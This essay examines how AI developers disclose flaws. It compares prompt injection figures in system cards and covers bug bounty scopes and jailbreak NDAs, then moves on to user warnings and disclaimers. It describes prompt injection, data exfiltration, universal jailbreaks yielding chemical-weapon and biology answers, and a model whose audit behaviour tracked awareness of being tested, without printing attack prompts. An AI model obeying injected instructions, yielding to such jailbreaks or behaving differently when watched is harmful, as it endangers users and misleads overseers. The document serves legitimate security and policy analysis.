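In the first half of 2026, VentureBeat twice compared what developers had published about prompt injection. In February, it found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card gave attack success rates by surface, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card had benchmark scores but no such breakdown. Google described Gemini 3 as its "most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models, but not absolute success rates by surface. The spring comparison covered newer models and added Meta.

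| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 series | Meta, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | System card of 244 pages, May 2026 | System card, April 2026 | Model card and a separate safety framework report | No card for a closed model; open weights and a set of safety tools |
| Published tests of prompt injection | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Connectors to other apps, using known attacks | None | AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks |
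| Rates for repeated attempts | Yes, up to 200 | No, a single score | No | No |

OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 went somewhat further than the table suggests, because it reported separate rates for each attack route. OpenAI's connector test in the table used only known attacks. Anthropic's cards warn against fixed collections of attacks because a model can do well on known attacks and still fail against a new one.

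The comparison rewards the kind of disclosure that Anthropic favours, and the amount a company publishes is a poor guide to the safety of its models. In the spring comparison, Google had published no prompt injection rates for the Gemini 3 series, but a Gemini 3 model later had the best result of any non-Anthropic model in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.1's card reports a 57% failure rate on one coding test. A buyer who judged each company by the worst number in its documents would penalise the company that had searched hardest for flaws.

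Meta's position is different because anyone can download its open-weight Llama models and test them directly. Whoever deploys a model also chooses its safeguards, so a success rate from Meta could describe the model but not the products built on it. The companies that make those products would have to measure and publish their own rates.

Even the most detailed cards omit things that readers need. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and their card reports an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal workings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic acknowledged that this lowers confidence in the results, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) found little or no estimate of how the awareness changes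 the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the audit may misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use, but they can't correct for it.

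## What happens to flaws that outsiders report

Outsiders, including security firms, academics and ordinary users, find many of the flaws in AI products. Anyone who wants to report a flaw privately needs a channel for doing so. The vendor then decides whether the flaw is in scope, meaning a kind it will consider. If it is, staff check the report and rate its severity (triage) before fixing or mitigating the flaw. Publication comes last and usually needs the vendor's agreement. A report can stall at any of these stages, and where it stalls largely determines whether users ever hear of the flaw.

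### Quick fixes at OpenAI

On 18 October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT's shared links through OpenAI's bug bounty. An attacker could create a shared conversation that exposed the private chats of any signed-in user who opened it. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the flaw on 21 October and raised its severity to critical. It finished the fix on 26 October. Two days later, Goyal (2026) published Parameter's full account in *Do the Math*. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that Parameter reported no real-world use of the flaw. OpenAI paid $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) called this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

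Users waited longer to hear about a flaw that the security company Check Point found in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting meant to stop private data from leaving a conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details came out on 5 November, almost seven weeks later. The timetable was similar for a leak of conversation data that Check Point had found earlier. OpenAI closed that leak on 20 February, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Check Point Research published *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) on 30 March.

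In all three cases, the public learned of the flaw only after the fix. Users therefore didn't know to stop using the affected feature while it was unsafe, which mattered most for those who had switched on Lockdown Mode because they handled sensitive material. But attackers didn't get a public description of the flaw either, and there is no sign that any had found it independently. Delaying disclosure is reasonable when a company can fix the flaw in eight days.

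These flaws were in the software around the model, so OpenAI could fix them by correcting that software. Prompt injection reports can take longer to resolve. The security company Radware reported several such attacks on ChatGPT in September 2025, and according to BeyondMachines, OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. That fix covered only the specific routes Radware had reported. Even a successful report therefore leaves other routes open, which the vendor may or may not mention.

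### Finding somewhere to report

OpenAI has a bounty programme and staff to run it, but many AI companies have no reporting channel at all. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods identified 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, in a standard file that lists security contacts, and through web searches. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

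Only 48 of all 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. The companies that build the underlying models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among vendors of data science platforms, 68% had no channel. The researchers suggest that attackers may find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot. They also think small companies that Gartner doesn't list are probably further behind. However, their record of policy changes stops in August 2025, and some large vendors have since widened their scope. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* mentions one such change, a public bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 for ways of extracting sensitive user data from ChatGPT through prompts.

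Someone who finds a flaw and a place to report it may still not know what will happen to the report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI, their proposed shared reporting system. Four of the 12 belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the rest to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between seven and 53 fields.

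Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive, or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Recipients of reports said it helps to know whether a finder has disclosed the flaw publicly or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Yet only Google's and CERT/CC's reporting forms include a question about this. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities.

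Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Some were security researchers, who tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Those reporting flaws wanted a short form, while those receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe, so the consultation is weaker evidence of practice elsewhere.

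### What vendors will consider

Even a company with a good reporting channel may refuse certain kinds of report. Piao, Li and Woods counted how often the policies that discuss AI accept or exclude each type of flaw. The table below shows some of their counts. Model extraction means copying a proprietary model by sending it queries, and hallucination means stating something false as if it were true.

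| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The denominators are small. The 27% for jailbreaks represents three of the 11 companies that mentioned them, so about 1% of the 264 companies said in a public policy that they would accept a jailbreak report. For hallucination, the study's introduction gives 17%, but its own count of one company accepting such reports and six excluding them comes to 14%.

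The researchers suggest that vendors tend to accept reports of model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. But self-interest can't explain the whole pattern, since vendors always accept reports about access to other people's data, which mainly hurts customers. A better explanation is that vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security rule and hesitate over flaws in what a model says. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most comparable software flaws, and four paid less.

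The study sorts the 264 companies into three profiles. It calls 46 of them proactive because they tell researchers where to send AI reports. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain how they judge them. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

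The largest group, 115 companies, is silent, meaning that they have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to address AI. These companies don't always refuse AI reports. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. But a finder can't know in advance how such a company will respond. The remaining 103 companies are restrictive: 96 have no channel, and seven explicitly reject AI reports.

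These profiles describe how clear a company is, not how much it accepts. Google, for example, is in the most encouraging group but excludes jailbreaks from its rewards.

### Why vendors keep the scope narrow

Vendors give several reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the problems could not be reproduced consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said the flaw could not be patched. OpenAI, for example, wrote that security issues in models are a poor fit for bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

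Google's first argument holds when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the user wants help with a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk. The argument about fixes is stronger, but it is mostly a reason not to pay for reports, since a company that paid for every new wording of a known jailbreak could spend a great deal and fix little. Without paying, the company could still read the reports, count them and tell users what they show.

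Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these fixes don't always need long-term research, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work in AI safety, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers before release. If their argument is right, a developer that turns away jailbreak reports also loses the examples it needs to block similar ones.

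A large volume of reports is a burden for developers. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published joint advice on applying vulnerability disclosure to safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* says the advice explores how far methods from computer security carry over. According to Professional Security, it covers both paid bounty programmes and disclosure programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports a warning that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable resources. The agencies advised developers to define the scope clearly, fix weaknesses they already know about before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

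They also wrote that such a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left several questions for further research, including how to judge a bypass's severity and how public a programme should be. So the guidance supports giving outsiders a way to report bypasses, but doesn't settle whether users should be told about a bypass before it is fixed.

A narrow scope also leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. Piao, Li and Woods compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors would accept reports about such content. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy failures and misses attacks that companies fixed quietly. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track these failures and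 share the data with outside researchers, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover all of them.

### Deciding whether a report is real

Triage is harder for AI systems because a model can produce convincing information that is false. Uzonyi (2026), an independent researcher, reports in *URGENT* that ChatGPT produced what looked like another person's medical information during normal use. The output could have been a serious leak, or the model could have invented the patient. Only OpenAI could check the output against its own records.

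OpenAI's bounty programme, which the company Bugcrowd hosts, first closed the report as "Not reproducible". Uzonyi filed again, and reviewers marked the second report as a duplicate. After a third, more urgent report, a reviewer reopened the case and wrote that a wider internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI gave the report its highest severity rating, paid $2,000 and marked the flaw as resolved.

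Uzonyi's account should be read with some caution. Its abstract says OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but a later passage says OpenAI did not confirm this, or even that the output contained personal information. OpenAI did accept that the report had led to a real flaw, which is enough to show the problem with closing such a report because nobody can reproduce the output. A rare leak and a one-off hallucination look the same from outside, and both are hard to reproduce. Uzonyi proposes that vendors check any report of leaked personal data against their own records before rejecting it, which seems a modest request given the harm a mistake could cause.

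Vendors also decide for themselves how serious a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the criteria are often unpublished and differ between companies, and that vendors have a reason to rate jailbreaks low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with industry partners, for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4.

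Under the scale, Anthropic may raise a rating when a jailbreak has no near-term mitigation, so a flaw that is hard to fix counts as more serious, but two of the vendors that Piao, Li and Woods studied gave the same fact as a reason to exclude reports. The scale also gives the full score for discoverability to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger, but it means that publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating, and that a confidential jailbreak keeps a lower rating even if an attacker has independently found it without anyone noticing.

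### Permission to publish

Some jailbreak bounties forbid finders from publishing a jailbreak even after it is fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's questions on dangerous biology. A non-disclosure agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme for its newer models and raised the top reward to $50,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

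Such terms are stricter than fixed-only or coordinated disclosure, because the finder has no right to publish even after the flaw is fixed. The developer could repair a jailbreak and never mention it. The agreements also don't clearly allow the finder to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working prompt for extracting weapons advice, or the model's answers to it, is dangerous. Disclosing that someone broke the safeguards in March and the developer fixed them in May doesn't carry that danger. An agreement that kept only the prompts and answers secret would provide most of the protection without hiding the developer's record.

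Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak for its Fable 5 model without signing an NDA. Finders aren't paid, but they may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak within days of its launch. They may be right, though Anthropic may also consider biological information harder to contain once it is out. But the difference in danger can't fully explain a ban on discussing flaws that have already been fixed.

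Strict terms can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an NDA. If a developer's NDA drives a finder to do that, a working example may become public before the flaw is fixed, which is what the NDA was meant to prevent.

### Silent fixes

A silent fix is one that the developer makes without telling the public. Such fixes are hard to count because outsiders usually learn of one only when somebody discloses it. Uzonyi's case is only a partial example because the silence was temporary. In July 2026, when the flaw was already marked as resolved, OpenAI had authorised him to say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". It told him that its analysis after the fix was still under way. The report became public on Bugcrowd in August, presumably with OpenAI's agreement.

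A short delay after a fix is normal, as the Lockdown Mode case shows, and OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had happened. But in this case, Uzonyi asked for a timeline and did not get one, so he had no date to wait for. If the output did contain a real person's medical information, that person had an interest in knowing even after the flaw was fixed, because a silent fix protects future users but does not help people whose data has already leaked.

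The case doesn't show how common silent fixes are. That is especially hard to learn about private programmes, because everyone who could report a silent fix may have signed an agreement not to. Piao, Li and Woods found ten companies whose programmes were entirely private and open only to invited researchers.

### Flaws that nobody fixes or announces

When a vendor decides that a reported flaw is out of scope or "intended behaviour", it usually stops handling the report. It hasn't agreed to a fix, so it will have no fix to announce, and it may not list the problem because it doesn't consider it a flaw. Google ruled this way on one of the data leaks in its coding tool Antigravity. A company can therefore follow a policy of disclosing only fixed flaws exactly and still say nothing about a weakness that several outsiders have reported.

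Finders whose reports are rejected are, in principle, free to publish them. This works reasonably well for many flaws. Someone who finds that a chatbot invents legal cases can post examples without helping an attacker, and users may learn from them. It works badly for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, because publishing the method would be reckless and a vague warning is easy to ignore.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI excluded problems with its models from its bug bounty and told researchers to report them to the email address Barton-Cooper used. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. xAI may still have acted on the report, but neither Barton-Cooper nor users had any way to know.

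Finders are in a similar position with Google, which directs complaints about model content to the feedback buttons in its products and to a form for reporting illegal material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and got no acknowledgement. Neither route lets a finder explain the method behind a jailbreak, and Google does not guarantee that it will act on the legal form. These tools may help Google notice bad answers in bulk, but they are a poor way to report a technique for producing such answers at will.

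Finders also face legal risk, and some will decide it is safer not to report at all. Testing a model for harmful output can break its terms of use, and a company's promise not to sue researchers, known as a safe harbour, may not cover the kinds of flaw its policy excludes. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't.

### Proposed reforms

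In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process they called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of what a model is for, so that outsiders could tell when it departs from them. The process would cover new kinds of problem as people found them. An independent panel would settle disputes between finders and vendors, and automated checks would help verify reports. The panel would help most directly, because a vendor could no longer dismiss a report by calling the flaw intended behaviour.

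The following year, Longpre and another group of colleagues made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. People who find flaws would submit standard reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes that give researchers legal protection. A shared coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, since one jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

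FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. It accepts every kind of flaw and requires only six fields. Finders first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and then fill in only the relevant details. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. By default the system stores nothing centrally, which lowers the risk of attackers stealing a whole collection of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI removes much of the work of submitting a report, but developers can still refuse to accept it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

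Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on what developers do after receiving a report. They want developers to publish their severity criteria and allow appeals, run programmes all year, and write NDAs that let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company, and publish how many jailbreaks it receives and how long fixes take. Piao, Li and Woods ask for less. They want every vendor to publish at least an email address, and companies that build on another developer's model to either forward relevant reports or tell finders whom to contact.

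Most of these reforms would get more reports to the right people. Whether users would learn about unfixed flaws depends on the rule for ending an embargo. The NDA proposal allows publication after a set period even if there is no fix, so a jailbreak that the developer never fixes could still be published. The clearinghouse would impose a limited embargo to allow "reasonable time to fix". Users would learn of unfixed flaws if it published once that time ran out, but if it kept extending the embargo until the developer was ready, it would handle prompt injection no better than a developer that discloses only fixed flaws.

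## How publication helps users protect themselves

A notice about an unfixed flaw protects users only if they see it, understand what it means for the task at hand, have a safer way to do that task, and choose the safer way. If 70% of users got through each step, only about 24% would get through all four and end up safer.

Individuals usually go through these steps alone, while doing something else. An organisation can go through them once, in advance, and then switch a feature off for everyone.

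### Seeing the notice

The most detailed disclosures are in documents that few ordinary users open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a 60-page system card, but ChatGPT's opening screen listed three broad limitations. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) credited OpenAI for the card but thought it unlikely to be relevant to an average user.

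Notices inside a product are easier to find, but people absorbed in a task still miss them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to do realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate, with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Some participants saw a static notice at the start, others a persistent reminder, and others an alert that interrupted their work. Only 24% of those shown the static notice confirmed that they had seen it.

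People perceived a risk 8.6% of the time with the static notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Fewer could say what was wrong: 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert. Every participant got some kind of notice, so the experiment can't show whether the static one helped. Interrupting people seems to work better than informing them at the outset, particularly when they can easily check the agent's work. The alert raised the rate of perceived risk from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, where checking took more effort.

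People can also misremember whether they saw a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who had seen an "AI" label before a chat recalled it afterwards, but 29.5% of those who had seen no label also recalled seeing one.

Sometimes a model's answer carries no warning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted how many answers explicitly stated that the model was not a qualified professional. That share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

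The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a disclaimer. Other tests found far more disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found almost none from late-2024 versions of the same model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that newer models asked about back pain included a disclaimer in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. Differences in prompts and model versions may explain much of the disagreement. The decline is clear for the prompts that Sharma and colleagues used, but it doesn't show how often people now see a medical warning in ordinary use.

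Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the disclaimers had disappeared. Models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought the warnings less necessary. Developers may also have had a commercial reason to drop them. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks that without disclaimers people worry less about false advice and use the product more.

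### Understanding what it means

A warning attached to every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one experiment they cite, which covered three kinds of task, these descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. They caution that there is still little evidence on such targeted notices.

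Some people take a warning as reassurance. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that one respondent became more confident in an AI's information because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. The study surveyed the attitudes of 52 people, and its measure of influence looks unreliable because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, close to the 3.26 they gave a banner at the top.

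Li and colleagues found a similar reaction in a larger group. People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often reported trusting agents more afterwards. One took the warning about the agent as evidence that someone was looking after them, saying it had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### Safer options and what they cost

Users can limit what a misled model can do, but they can't make the model harder to mislead. Each limit removes some of the convenience that made the product attractive.

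| Option | What it limits | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Routes by which private data could leave | Live browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and some image tools |
| Logged-out browsing | What an agent can read or do in the user's name | Tasks that need an account, such as sorting email |
| Restricted credentials | The damage an agent can do with its access | Time to set up, and any task beyond those permissions |
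| Permission for each website | Where an agent can act | Help on every other site |
| Approval of risky actions | Purchases, posts and data sharing that the user did not intend | Speed, and the freedom to leave the agent alone |

*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Lockdown Mode leaves memory, file uploads and conversation sharing unchanged. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode stops every leak, and a flaw that Check Point found in the mode showed that it does not. Instructions hidden in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answers. A lawyer who fears that a client's file will leak therefore gains more from the mode than one who fears that a doctored document will skew a summary.

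There seem to be no public figures on how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because many people may have correctly decided they don't need it.

There is more evidence about approval prompts, much of it about people switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent take every action without asking, known as "YOLO mode". The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful user could not make an informed decision. Reports of trouble don't show how common YOLO mode is among users in general.

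Experienced users who approve an AI agent's actions automatically may be replacing routine approval with closer supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Refusing requests can also be frustrating. One person interviewed for that study refused several, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

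### Choosing the safer option

The best evidence that people will act on a security warning comes from web browsers, whose users turned back at most malware and phishing warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported on more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) put the average for Chrome's malware warnings at a fifth.

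Users were less careful about SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a site's secure connection is genuine. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings, and Chrome users continued past 70.2% (WeLiveSecurity, 2013). The researchers said the Chrome figure meant that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was raising too many false ones. Google later changed the layout of Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice. The share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the redesign largely failed to make people understand the threat.

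A browser warning stops people just before they open a particular dangerous page and offers an obvious way back. AI disclaimers usually do none of this, and they had weaker effects in experiments that measured what people did with AI advice.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. But students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction.

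A disclaimer helped people use AI advice on one of two tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. On the logic questions, a reminder to verify the advice raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 44% to 56%. The share of good advice they accepted rose from 66% to 71%, though that could be chance. The reminder did not clearly improve how people used advice on the bean estimates. The researchers warn that the effect may fade once people have seen the reminder many times.

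More specific warnings have had mixed results in trials based on self-reports. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. In the trial, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

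Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by nearly 0.2 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which could be due to chance, and their willingness to repair the relationship barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the banners changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its influence. This overstates the contrast, since a fall of 0.11 is hardly different from one of 0.09, but the trial makes a large protective effect unlikely.

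*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a better result from a trial in which telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose gave people new information, whereas a plain "AI" label added almost none, because about 98% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI.

Knowing about a flaw in advance doesn't always protect people. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false answers had not changed their trust in AI. One participant who had become suspicious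 said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* describes research on disclaimers as inconclusive, but cites a study in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. Contacting a professional is a concrete step, whereas "check important info" doesn't tell people how to check. An Elevated Risk label gives people the choice of a safer setting, but none of the trials described here offered that choice and counted how many people took it. The trials are therefore better evidence about disclaimers on answers than about warnings on risky features.

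### What organisations can do

According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, administrators can create a role that puts its members in Lockdown Mode and choose which apps and actions remain available to them, so an organisation doesn't need every employee to notice a banner. A hospital could apply that role to staff who handle patient records and leave the full product to its communications team. Jungco points out that someone still has to decide which work needs the restrictions, because they remove features used for research and automation.

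Organisations can also make better use of detailed disclosures than individuals can. A security team can read a system card before a purchase, compare attack success rates for its planned use, and ask for missing figures as a condition of buying. For example, Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring to a company buying a coding agent than to one buying an agent to operate a computer. Hardly any individual will do this for a chatbot subscription. Large buyers have the most bargaining power, though a small firm can refuse a feature that a developer admits is unsafe for its purposes.

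Companies that pass a warning on to staff also need safeguards that work when the person reading an answer ignores the warning. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) advises companies that use AI advisers for high-stakes questions to keep audit trails, review answers and have a way to escalate doubtful cases.

### Does a warning shift responsibility to the user?

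Willison doubted that it was reasonable to expect end users of Anthropic's browser extension, piloted in 2025, to make good decisions about its security risks. If they can't, a warning shifts the burden from the company that built the product to customers less able to carry it. OpenAI's labels do this explicitly, because labelled features lose the standard warranties. Ibrahim and colleagues add that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

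Supporters of disclosure can reply that silence leaves users exposed to the same attack and takes away their choice. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection, for example, has no reason to log an agent out of their bank account. This argument is good when users have a real alternative, but weaker for employees who have to use the tool or customers who can reach a company only through its chatbot.

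The reply also depends on the warning doing no harm. If the extra trust that Li and colleagues observed led people to give agents riskier tasks, a badly designed warning could be worse than none. Their study did not test this, because it recorded what people said about their trust but not which tasks they later delegated.

A developer can disclose a risk and still help users manage it. By default, Anthropic's extension asked for confirmation before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, so a user who ignored every warning still had some protection. The redesigned Chrome warning supports this approach, since it made people safer mostly by making the safe choice easier.

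A warning also doesn't necessarily transfer legal responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case described by Blanchard and colleagues, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. It was not ruling on a disclaimer, so the case is only indirect evidence, but Blanchard and colleagues think disclosure gives organisations limited protection from liability.

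### Failures that need no attacker

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but a model can give a wrong dose or rank job applicants unfairly without one. An essay on timboucher.ca usefully distinguishes acute harms, such as a data breach, from diffuse ones, such as bias. The writer accepts that a security vulnerability may need to stay private until the company can patch it. For most other failures, the writer argues from personal experience that people work out what is wrong and what to do about it through public discussion, while private reports let companies play the problem down.

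Security is a weak reason to keep ordinary failures secret. If a developer publishes that its model often misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs, an attacker gains very little, and a patient or pharmacist knows to check that kind of answer. Publishing some flaws does help people exploit them. For example, an applicant who learns which phrases a screening model favours can add them to a CV. In that case, the developer could publish the size and direction of the bias but withhold the phrases.

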